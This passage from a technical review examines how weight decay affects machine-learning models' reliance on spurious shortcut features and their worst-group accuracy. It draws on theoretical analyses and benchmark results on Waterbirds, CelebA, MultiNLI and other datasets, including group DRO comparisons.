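|β| = max(|a| − √(μ(μ + κγ)), 0)/m

The loading reaches zero at the critical strength

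κ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ

For a spurious feature with a = 0.6, μ = 0.2 and γ = 1, any κ above 1.6 removes the feature. An invariant feature with γ = 0 keeps its loading of 0.1 however large κ becomes. With μ = 0.4, a κ of 0.5 is enough to remove the spurious feature, but decay has already removed the invariant one. The environment penalty can only shrink loadings, so no value of κ will bring the invariant feature back.

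Too little decay is also a problem, because the critical strength rises to 3.5 at μ = 0.1 and grows without limit as μ approaches zero. Without decay on θ, the model can avoid the environment penalty by shrinking w and enlarging θ to keep their product the same. Removing the shortcut in this model therefore requires some weight decay, but μ must stay below the invariant feature's own signal.

In practice, γ must be estimated from a limited sample, so even a perfectly stable feature will seem to vary a little. With 256 examples per environment, one common estimate gave the invariant feature an average γ of 0.029, against 5.1 for the shortcut. At κ = 100, even this small γ adds 2.9 to a decay of 0.2. With 8,192 examples, the added decay is only 0.05.

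### Tests on ReLU networks and images

The researchers first checked the critical strength in the single-feature product model, with decay set to 0.15 or 0.2. The measured values closely matched predictions in the settings that passed their quality checks. They then trained ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero, on one invariant feature, one shortcut and four noise features. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 32 units. A penalty that matches average hidden values between environments again removed the shortcut at a finite strength. V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments, shrank the shortcut gradually but did not remove it completely.

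Their image test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. In training, a bright marker in the corner predicted the label better than the digit did, but the marker's correlation with the label was reversed in testing. "Marker response" below is the average change in the network's output when the marker appears, expressed relative to ordinary training. "Digit AUC" measures how well the network ranks the digits after averaging out the marker's effect.

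| Digits in the four environments | Training | Marker response | Digit AUC | AUC with marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Ordinary | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Identical | Matched averages, κ = 10⁶ | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Different | Ordinary | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, κ = 10³ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |

The penalties worked best when all environments contained the same digits, because there were then no differences in the digits for them to act on. In the rows for ordinary training, the networks ranked the digits almost perfectly. Weight decay, with an L2 penalty of about 0.00086, had therefore not suppressed the invariant feature, but the marker outweighed it.

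These experiments do not test the threshold in μ, because Wang and colleagues held decay fixed along each path, at 0.2 or 0.05 in the ReLU networks, and varied only the environment penalties. It is still a prediction that a nonlinear network loses its weaker features one by one as decay increases.

### Why training without decay still favours small weights

In the ridge example, the model ignored the shortcut when λ was zero, so the penalty seemed to cause the model's reliance on it. That baseline depends on squared error, which is smallest when every prediction equals its label. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−q)), where the margin q is the label (+1 or −1) times the model's score. A larger margin always lowers this loss, and no finite margin brings it to zero.

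Suppose the model can classify every training example correctly. Gradient descent then goes on enlarging the weights indefinitely, and only their direction settles down. For a linear model, the direction approaches that of the solution to

minimise ‖w‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

As λ shrinks to zero, the weights of an L2-penalised model approach the same direction that training without weight decay approaches in the long run, so both select the same classifier. Training without weight decay therefore doesn't remove the tendency towards small weights.

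A similar result holds for many neural networks. *ImpMIA* (2025) restates it for ReLU networks whose output scales with a power of the weights. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent with very small steps converges in direction to a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest-norm solution. Under those conditions, the weights are a weighted sum of the gradients of the examples' margins. Training with weight decay stops at weights of the same form, because the decay term balances those gradients there. The first-order conditions don't guarantee the smallest norm overall, so two networks may both meet them and still use different features.

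### Memorising the minority can cost less than using the invariant feature

A preference for small weights does not always favour a shortcut. In the two-feature example, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 are w_u = 1 and w_s = 0. The result changes when the model has many other features it can use to memorise individual examples.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) worked this out for a linear classifier in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In their setting, u is a noisy copy of the label, s is a much cleaner signal of the spurious attribute, and the input also contains N coordinates of pure noise. When N is far larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. The model can then fit an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to the weights,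 which hardly changes its predictions on other examples. Each example memorised this way adds to the squared norm of the weights.

A model that uses s fits the majority with one moderate weight and has to memorise only the minority. Its squared norm can be as small as a constant plus a term proportional to the number of minority examples. A model that uses u has to memorise every example on which u is too noisy, so its squared norm grows in proportion to the size of the whole training set. For example, if the noise in u has variance 1, u has the wrong sign on 16% of examples. With 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority, the model would have to memorise at least about 160 to use u, but only about 50 to use s.

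Their Theorem 1 makes this comparison rigorous. With enough noise coordinates, the smallest-norm classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. With no noise coordinates and equal weight for each group, the error can be below a quarter. The conditions are extreme. The minority can make up at most 1 in 2,001 examples and must contain at least 100, so the dataset needs more than 200,000 examples. The theorem shows that the mechanism can occur, but not how strong it is in an ordinary dataset.

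The experiments used milder conditions. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and a 10% minority, Sagawa and colleagues trained logistic regression without a penalty on random ReLU features, reweighting the groups to count equally. Worst-group error was lowest, at 28.5%, in a model too small to fit all the data, and levelled off at around 55% in the largest models. When they removed the signal from s or made the groups equally large, bigger models no longer did worse.

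Waterbirds gave a similar result. The best worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 random features, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4%. These models also had no explicit weight decay, so it cannot have caused their errors. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size made large models better on the worst group. This also fits the memorisation account, because removing majority examples should help if using u had required memorising too many of them.

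### Cross-entropy can favour a shortcut even when the invariant feature is perfect

A noisy u may give the model a good reason to rely on other features. In Waterbirds, however, the bird determines the label, so label noise is not why a model would rely on the background. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets u exactly equal to the label. The shortcut s is +B or −B and agrees with the label on 90% of examples, and the remaining coordinates are noise.

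A rough calculation shows why the shortcut can still give a smaller norm. To get a margin of 1 on every example, a model that uses u needs a weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1. A model that uses s needs a weight of only 1/B to get that margin on the majority. This weight gives each of the k minority examples a margin of −1, so memorisation has to add 2. With d noise coordinates, and ignoring interference between examples, memorisation adds about 4k/d to the squared norm. The total is 1/B² + 4k/d, which is well below 1 when the shortcut is large and there are many more noise coordinates than minority examples.

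Puli and colleagues prove a careful version of this and show that it can hold with fewer weights than training examples. In their experiment, with B = 10, 300 input coordinates and 1,000 training examples, logistic regression classified all the training data correctly. On new data, it classified about 90% of the majority and 30% of the minority correctly. After 50,000 passes, when its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, the model still did worse than chance on test data with the correlation reversed. They report the same reliance on the shortcut with an L2 penalty.

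They attribute the problem to uneven margins. Cross-entropy allows the majority to have much larger margins than the minority, whereas a model that uses only u gives every example the same margin. They prove that a linear model with equal margins on every example must ignore s if there are fewer input coordinates than examples. This also explains why the baseline in the ridge example was harmless, because squared error pushes every margin towards 1.

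Their remedy is to change the loss so that very large margins are penalised as well. They tested four such losses, all on networks trained with weight decay:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, cross-entropy | Range for the four losses |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Each average comes from only two runs, and the CelebA baseline varied by more than nine points. Still, all four losses improved on cross-entropy on all three datasets, with weight decay tuned for each method. Much of the shortcut problem therefore seems to come from the loss.

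Weight decay may even help limit the margins. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under ordinary training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best model was trained with large values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 in the majority and the minority alike. They suggest that this combination makes training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. The comparison changes both settings together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is due to decay.

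### Gradient descent can learn the shortcut first

Small-norm arguments concern the end of training, but a shortcut can also dominate because the network learns it earlier. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. Early in training, a spurious feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size times its correlation with the label. If s also has much less noise relative to its size than u does, the output on majority examples soon depends almost entirely on s.

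Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a similar condition for very wide networks, whose early training resembles that of a linear model. They find that if the majority's share is α, the network learns the spurious feature first when 2α − 1 times that feature's strength exceeds the invariant feature's strength. In that case, the average network misclassifies the minority until some point in training. With a 95% majority, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the spurious feature has to be only about 11% stronger than the invariant one to be learned first.

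If strength means squared size, this is the condition ρσ² > 1 from the two-feature example, which determined whether a strong enough ridge penalty would make the model misclassify the minority. The conditions match because gradient descent that starts from zero first moves the weights in proportion to each feature's covariance with the label, and as λ grows, ridge weights approach the same proportions. So a network early in training relies on the shortcut about as much as a heavily penalised linear model does.

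### The XOR result

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a network may not correct this early mistake within the time it would otherwise need to learn the task. Each input is a list of d values of +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR), and neither value predicts the label by itself. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except on a minority of examples.

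They train both layers of a ReLU network with SGD on the logistic loss, using new examples at every step. Training goes through three stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal also grow, but from a far smaller start, and the network soon predicts from the shortcut alone.
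3. Once majority examples have large margins, their gradients become tiny. The majority supplies most of the data, so the XOR signal almost stops growing.

As d increases, majority accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% and minority accuracy approaches zero. Without the shortcut, about the same number of training steps would have been enough to learn XOR.

Neither weight decay nor memorisation contributes to this suppression, because the update rule contains no decay and the network never sees the same training example twice. But the theorem covers only two-layer networks on this kind of data, and it requires the minority's share to shrink faster than 1/log d.

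The outcome can be better when the minority share is fixed. In simulations with enough minority examples, several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with simplified equations for a single neuron. If q is the minority's share, the shortcut stops growing when the typical margin reaches log((1 − q)/q), and the signal then grows at the rate 2q(1 − q)·log((1 − q)/q). This rate is 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so the main effect of a rarer minority is that neurons learn the signal later.

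They don't consider weight decay, but one can add it to these equations by subtracting μ times each weight from that weight's rate of change. For a 1% minority, a routine μ of 0.0001 changes the signal's growth rate by less than 1%. At μ = 0.05 the rate rises from 0.09 to 0.14, because decay keeps the shortcut smaller, which leaves larger gradients for the signal. At μ = 0.3 the rate is negative and the network never learns the signal. These equations describe a single neuron, so they can't settle what happens in a real network, but they show that decay can speed up the learning of an invariant feature at one strength and prevent it at another.

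### What would count against weight decay

Even comparing the same training with and without weight decay can mislead, because a network without decay approaches its small-norm direction only after very many steps. Two runs of equal length may differ because one is further along, even though both would eventually reach similar solutions.

In theory, weight decay can do the most harm when it is strong. In the product model, decay removes a feature only when μ reaches the size of that feature's signal, so a setting of 0.0001 would remove almost nothing. Some researchers use far stronger decay to expose a shortcut. Puli and colleagues note that Correct-n-Contrast, a method that begins by training a model to rely on the spurious feature, needs settings as high as 1 on Waterbirds to get its published results. The threshold formula would predict this if the background is the strongest signal in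 the training data.

Strong decay also penalises memorisation, so a network may stop fitting some minority examples that it used to memorise, which lowers its training accuracy on them. Its accuracy on new minority images need not fall, because memorised noise did not help there. Whether the network learns the invariant feature instead depends partly on how much those examples count in the loss. In ordinary training, a 1% group contributes little, so failing to fit it can add less to the loss than learning the invariant feature would add to the weight penalty. Reweighting increases the loss from failing to fit the group.

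## What happens to worst-group accuracy when weight decay is varied in ordinary training?

On image benchmarks, moderate weight decay has mostly raised worst-group accuracy a little or left it about the same. On MultiNLI, much stronger decay lowered it sharply. Both results come from Izmailov and colleagues, who trained the same network at several weight decay strengths (λ) and retrained its last layer each time to distinguish a badly weighted last layer from a damaged representation.

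### Four image datasets

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned the image networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet, using SGD and varying only λ, which they set to 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.01. The image datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, FMOW and CXR-14. CXR-14 consists of chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, the tube that treats it, so a network can learn to look for the tube. The score for CXR-14 is the lower of two AUCs, one for sick patients with a drain and one for those without.

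The table gives worst-group results at λ = 0.0001, with standard deviations over three runs, and describes what happened without decay.

| Dataset | Trained network | After last-layer retraining | Result at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 ± 2.0 | 91.1 ± 0.8 | Below the best before retraining, close to the best after it |
| CelebA | 44.0 ± 2.1 | 89.4 ± 0.9 | Lowest of all settings before retraining, highest after it |
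| FMOW | 31.4 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 | Some decay gave a better representation |
| CXR-14 (AUC) | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 71.6 ± 0.5 | Competitive |

On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting. This suggests that decay didn't hurt minority groups at these strengths. After retraining, the network without decay had the highest worst-group accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that strong decay makes the last layer rely less on the spurious feature but leaves the representation the same or slightly worse.

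CelebA therefore gives weak support to the first part of the claim, that decay shrinks the invariant feature, since decay made hair colour at most a little harder to decode. It gives stronger support to the second part, that decay fails to remove the spurious feature. The trained network's worst-group accuracy was 44.0% at λ = 0.0001, and the lowest setting was only about 5 points below the best, so the best can't have been much above 49%. That is still 40 points short of what the same kind of network achieves with a new last layer. Decay reduced the network's reliance on gender but did not come close to eliminating it. The third part, that decay lowers worst-group accuracy, is wrong for CelebA over this range.

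Five points is not a large effect here, because the validation set contains only 182 blond men and five points amounts to about nine photographs. Three runs at a single setting had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the paper doesn't state how many runs each value of λ received. The direction of the effect does agree with the results of Puli and colleagues, whose best CelebA model combined a large λ with a large learning rate.

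The range of λ matters too. The CelebA runs took about 32,600 steps at an average learning rate of 0.0015. Under plain SGD, a weight that did not affect the loss would shrink by 0.5% at λ = 0.0001 and by 39% at λ = 0.01. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, would raise those figures to about 5% and 99% at its usual setting of 0.9. The routine λ of 0.0001 hardly changes the pretrained weights with or without momentum, so comparing it with zero tests very little. The upper end of the range, 0.01, is a more serious test, but it is still only a hundredth of the largest λ that Izmailov and colleagues tried with group DRO on Waterbirds.

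### Why the other image datasets say less

The network was pretrained on ImageNet and could already recognise the birds, so Waterbirds results are weak evidence on whether weight decay stops a network from learning the invariant feature. Strong decay could in principle destroy the network's existing ability to recognise birds, but it evidently did not over this range of decay values.

On FMOW, some weight decay improved the representation, but a shortcut doesn't necessarily mislead the network in the smaller regions. Last-layer retraining also uses held-out images from the same later years as the test images, so it adapts the network to the later period as well as balancing the regions. Decay may have helped only by reducing overfitting to the older images, so the result doesn't show that it protected an invariant feature from a spurious one.

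CXR-14 has no known images of healthy patients with a chest drain, so Izmailov and colleagues could not build a balanced set in which the drain stopped predicting the label. They fitted the new layer to all the held-out data instead, which improved the AUC by less than 3 points. Because a network that uses the drain is never tested on the healthy patients it would misdiagnose, the AUC reflects only the cases it misses among patients without a drain.

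A weight decay sweep on networks trained from scratch would avoid the problem of inherited features, and CelebA looks like the best of these benchmarks for it. Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and found that it was uncompetitive on Waterbirds and FMOW but came much closer to the pretrained networks on CelebA.

### Strong decay on MultiNLI

The MultiNLI sweep covered a far wider range of λ. It used BERT-Base, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and the AdamW optimiser, which multiplies λ by the learning rate when it shrinks the weights. The learning rate started at only 0.00001, so even λ = 1 is weaker decay than the number suggests. The second column below estimates how much of its size an unused weight would lose during training, assuming batches of 16 examples as in the other MultiNLI runs. The last column is the worst-group accuracy of a new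 layer fitted to detect negation words, the spurious feature.

| λ | Loss of an unused weight | Average accuracy | Worst group | Worst group after retraining | Worst group, detecting negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| 1 | 28% | 81.4 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 90.1 |
| 3 | 62% | 74.5 | 43.0 | 66.0 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 96% | 63.5 | 23.4 | 39.9 | 66.0 |
| 30 | over 99% | 57.0 | 15.2 | 28.9 | 59.3 |
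| 100 | over 99% | 46.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 53.0 |

At λ = 3, all three parts of the claim seem to hold. Worst-group accuracy is 23.1 points lower than without decay, while average accuracy is only 7.8 points lower. Retraining the last layer reduces the worst-group gap to 7.8 points, so roughly a third of the damage is in the representation and two thirds in how the last layer weights it. The network lost information about how the two sentences relate but kept the shortcut, negation, which became easier to decode.

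This is the strongest evidence for the claim in any of the sweeps, but a simpler explanation is that strong decay erases what the model learned in pretraining, because it pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values. A BERT-Base trained from random weights without decay had an average accuracy of 59.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 26.0%, or 45.4% after retraining. A new layer trained to detect negation from its features reached 94.9% worst-group accuracy. The model at λ = 3 falls between this model and the normal pretrained one on average accuracy and on worst-group accuracy before and after retraining, and it nearly matches the randomly initialised model on negation detection. At λ = 10, worst-group accuracy after retraining is 39.9%, close to the 37.4% of a pretrained BERT-Base that had never been trained on MultiNLI.

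Without decay, DeBERTa-Large, a newer language model, had higher average accuracy than BERT-Large (90.2% against 84.6%) but was worse at detecting negation (68.3% against 79.0%). Weaker models generally seem to represent negation more clearly on this dataset, whatever the cause of the weakness, so decay may not have acted on the invariant feature in particular. Recognising a word like "never" takes much less knowledge of language than deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, so a model that is losing its pretraining can retain that ability more easily.

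The results at λ = 1 are more relevant to practice. Worst-group accuracy fell by 2.9 points, somewhat more than the usual variation between runs (1.1 points in the other MultiNLI experiments). Retraining the last layer gave 74.6%, the best result in the sweep, so the representation still had the features a new last layer needed. The original last layer had only come to rely slightly more on negation, the reverse of what happened on CelebA. At λ = 0.01, a common setting for AdamW, an unused weight would shrink by only 0.3%, and any effect would probably be too small to measure.

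In the MultiNLI sweep, the representation got worse only at settings that also lowered average accuracy by at least 7.8 points, so anyone who chose λ by average accuracy on held-out data would have rejected these severe cases. This fits the pattern Izmailov and colleagues found across dozens of image networks, where worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost in a straight line with average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW.

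### Decay without pretraining

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports a very different result for small networks trained from scratch. The paper studies training methods that use masks, which mark the pixels a network should ignore. One such method, R³ (short for "right for the right reasons"), adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the masked pixels and an L2 penalty on all the weights.

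One of their datasets, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey patch to a corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the patch reveals the label in every training image and is random in the test images. Ordinary training without decay had a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%, and R³ reached 85.4%.

The masks may not explain the improvement. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of training images that had masks and left λ unchanged, accuracy hardly changed. When they varied both for R³ and three other methods on Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy did not depend on the share of masks, but it dropped quickly as λ moved above or below its tuned value. R³ deteriorated rapidly when they lowered λ in proportion to the share of masks. They suggest that weight decay may have been the main source of robustness in many earlier mask-based methods, or at least necessary for it.

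The experiment included runs with no masks, where R³ is ordinary training with an L2 penalty. If accuracy really was the same in those runs, weight decay alone accounts for most of the rise from 22.4% to 85.4%. That would be by far the largest benefit of decay to a worst group in these experiments, and the training data contained no minority examples.

The patch is probably hard for a network with small weights to use. It covers few pixels and can appear in any corner, and the network must distinguish ten shades of grey, which requires a steep response to brightness. The strokes of a digit cover more pixels and differ more between classes. As in the ridge analysis, decay would favour the feature that needs smaller weights, which here is the invariant one. The pattern was less clear on Decoy DERM, which adds coloured patches to images of skin lesions. The share of masks mattered somewhat more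 there, and Ghitu and colleagues warn against both too much and too little decay.

Ghitu and colleagues also argue that heavy regularisation will "significantly hamper learning from core features", because the L2 penalty takes no account of which features are relevant. Their results on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, give some idea of this effect. About half of the benign lesions in ISIC appear next to a coloured patch, which the masks cover. The researchers calculated a bound on how much the gradient of the output can vary when the pixels in a region change. Under R³ the bound fell from 0.42 to 0.0017 for the masked regions and from 0.45 to 0.002 for the rest of the image, so the network became more than 200 times less sensitive to both. Average accuracy over the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 63.0%.

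On ISIC, worst-group accuracy therefore rose when invariant features were suppressed. We would expect this if the spurious feature lost at least as much influence as the invariant one. But R³ combines weight decay with a penalty on the masked pixels, and both act on the same weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much decay contributed to either change.

### When researchers tune the decay

A more recent benchmark covers more datasets and uses larger tuning budgets. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on seven image datasets. They searched over learning rates, two optimisers and values of λ up to 0.01, with 100 to 200 trials for each method and dataset, and averaged the chosen setting over five runs. Their comparison of tuned L2 decay with no decay looks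 like this:

| Dataset | Label | Groups | Worse group, no decay | Worse group, tuned L2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | wavy hair | gender | 83.65 | 83.76 | +0.11 |
| UTKFace | gender | race | 91.86 | 91.78 | −0.08 |
| FairFace | ethnicity | gender | 66.71 | 66.34 | −0.37 |
| Facet | visible face | gender | 64.24 | 64.25 | +0.01 |
| HAM10000 (AUC) | malignant lesion | age | 84.85 | 84.68 | −0.17 |
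| Fitz17k (AUC) | malignant lesion | skin type | 88.30 | 88.39 | +0.09 |
| Waterbirds | bird type | background | 83.38 | 84.20 | +0.82 |

Each change is within the standard deviation of at least one of the two results it compares. Tan and colleagues also report the accuracy gap between the groups and two measures of equal treatment. Of the 28 differences on these four measures, 21 are below half a point. For comparison, replacing the ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the Waterbirds figure by 4.3 points. Tan and colleagues recommend spending less of the tuning budget on weight decay.

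Tan and colleagues divide the test images by background only, so the scores in this table are not worst-group accuracies in the sense used elsewhere for Waterbirds. The waterbirds on land share a group with the far more numerous landbirds on land, so a network can misclassify many of these waterbirds and still score 84%.

Another measure, equalised odds, addresses the question more directly. It takes the difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds for each type of bird, then averages these differences. The average was 33.5 points with tuned decay and 30.9 points without decay. So by this measure decay slightly increased the influence of the background, even though the score in the table went up. The 2.6-point increase is smaller than the standard deviation of the runs with decay, which was 3.3 points, so it is weak evidence of harm at best.

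An L1 penalty on Waterbirds made results more equal across backgrounds, but probably by suppressing both the bird and the background. The difference between backgrounds shrank to 11.2 points, while overall accuracy fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. About 78% of the test images show landbirds, so a network that always answered "landbird" would have done equally well.

Tan and colleagues' method of choosing settings also limits the comparison. For each dataset, they picked the model whose accuracies on the two groups came closest to the best that any model achieved on each. They would have rejected a value of λ that hurt one group in favor of a better one, so it would not appear in the table. The benchmark therefore shows that weight decay has little effect on a carefully tuned network, but it provides almost no evidence about a network whose λ was chosen carelessly or by average accuracy alone.

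Other training choices can affect worst-group accuracy much more than weight decay does, so a decay sweep that holds them fixed may not carry over to other settings. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned several families of pretrained models until the training loss was close to zero. Larger models generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable method of balancing the labels. On CelebA and CivilComments, showing examples with the rarer label more often made worst-group accuracy collapse late in training. Discarding examples with the more common label avoided the collapse on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples with the rarer label, which the network sees repeatedly. Decay could well have a different effect in such runs, because it also restrains memorisation.

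### Are invariant features erased or just given little weight?

In most of these networks, the last layer gives the invariant feature too little weight. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is 44.0% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO stopped at its best point on held-out data. After last-layer retraining, this 46.6-point gap shrinks to 1.7 points. On Waterbirds, ordinary training is slightly ahead after retraining, at 91.1% against 89.9%. Group DRO thus produces almost the same representation as ordinary training, even though it directly targets the worst group.

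The length of training has a similar effect. Izmailov and colleagues found that five or fewer passes through the data were enough to learn a nearly optimal representation on every dataset. Further training sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy, but accuracy after retraining the last layer stayed roughly constant. The original last layer had started to weight the spurious feature more heavily, while information about the invariant feature remained available.

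Training can also make the spurious feature harder to decode from the representation, as happened with gender in many of the networks trained on CelebA. These networks used the routine λ of 0.0001, so the effect doesn't require strong weight decay. Waterbirds and FMOW showed no consistent trend, and training on MultiNLI made both the label and the negation words easier to decode.

Last-layer retraining can't detect information that was present in earlier layers and disappeared on the way. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, looked for such losses. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and collected the values from all its layers. They then fitted a linear classifier to these values on group-balanced data, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and kept only the features with the largest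 weights. Finally, they trained a new classifier on the selected features, using balanced data that the network had not seen before. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, compares with that of last-layer retraining as follows:

| Dataset | Last layer only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 85.99 ± 0.74 | 88.59 ± 0.48 |
| Waterbirds | 92.76 ± 0.37 | 90.85 ± 0.45 |
| HAM10000 | 67.31 ± 2.61 | 69.69 ± 1.84 |

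The 2.6-point gain on CelebA suggests that the network discards some useful information before the last layer. This loss would account for less than a fifth of the errors that remain after last-layer retraining. The gain on HAM10000 is within the variation between runs, and on Waterbirds the extra features made the result worse. Most of the selected features came from the later layers.

Even the CelebA result is uncertain. Hameed and colleagues tuned the all-layer method more than the baseline, and their 88.59% is no better than the 89.4% that Izmailov and colleagues got from the last layer of a ResNet-50 alone. If invariant features disappear in the middle of the network, the loss of features is small at ordinary settings. Hameed and colleagues did not vary weight decay, so their experiment can't show whether stronger decay increases that loss. Repeating the experiment at each λ of the MultiNLI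 sweep would help settle this, since the representation clearly lost information in that sweep.

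## Why does strong weight decay help when minority groups are given more weight?

Group DRO and reweighting give minority examples more influence on training, and both have worked much better with strong weight decay. In ordinary training, the same decay has lowered worst-group accuracy. The usual explanation for the difference is that decay stops the network from memorising the minority examples, and the group weights then determine what it learns instead.

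### The group DRO experiments

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text. Their version of group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it increases the weights of groups with high losses and then updates the network on the weighted loss.

They used three settings:

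- **Standard:** λ = 0.0001 for images and no penalty for text, with 300 passes through Waterbirds, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI.
- **Strong decay:** λ = 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.
- **Early stopping:** the standard penalty, but only one pass through the image datasets and three through MultiNLI.

Each cell below gives training accuracy, then test accuracy.

| Setting | Dataset | Ordinary, average | Group DRO, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
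|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 97.3 | 100.0 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 100.0 / 94.8 | 100.0 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 82.5 | 99.3 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong decay | Waterbirds | 97.6 / 95.7 | 99.1 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
| Strong decay | CelebA | 95.7 / 95.8 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
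| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 86.2 / 93.8 | 80.1 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 91.3 / 94.6 | 87.5 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 91.5 / 82.8 | 86.1 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

Strong decay lowered the worst-group test accuracy of ordinary training on both image datasets. On Waterbirds it fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, and this drop is direct evidence that decay can hurt a minority group. On CelebA it fell from 41.1% to 37.8%, but the test set has so few blond men that sampling error alone could explain the difference.

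Average accuracy barely reflected the harm to the worst group. With strong decay, it fell by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and rose by one point on CelebA, so anyone choosing between the two CelebA networks by average accuracy would have picked the one with strong decay. But in the MultiNLI sweep by Izmailov and colleagues, the settings that badly hurt the worst group also clearly lowered average accuracy.

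The early-stopping results suggest that decay did not do this damage by suppressing the invariant feature in particular. After one pass with the standard penalty, ordinary training had even lower worst-group accuracy, at 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA. In both settings the network also misclassified most of the worst group's training images. Ordinary training seems to fit small groups poorly whenever something prevents it from fitting all the data. The strong-decay runs also used a lower learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, so slower training may account for some of the drop.

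With group DRO, strong decay raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 86.7% on CelebA. Early stopping did about as well. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven weight decay penalties from 0.01 to 10 on BERT, and worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or got worse. A likely reason is that strong decay again erased what BERT learned in pretraining, which early stopping largely preserves.

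### A small numerical case

Suppose a network can classify Waterbirds images using either the background or the bird, and can either memorise the training images that the chosen feature gets wrong or leave them misclassified. This gives four possible solutions. The losses and squared norms below are made-up round numbers, chosen to match the earlier finding that memorising a few minority examples can require a smaller weight norm than using the invariant feature (the bird) and memorising every example on which it is unclear.

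The total cost is the weighted loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Ordinary training gives the minority 5% of the weight and balanced training gives it 50%.

| Solution | Majority loss | Minority loss | ‖w‖² | λ = 0.0001, ordinary | λ = 0.0001, balanced | λ = 0.1, ordinary | λ = 0.1, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, minority memorised | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Background only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
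| Bird only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
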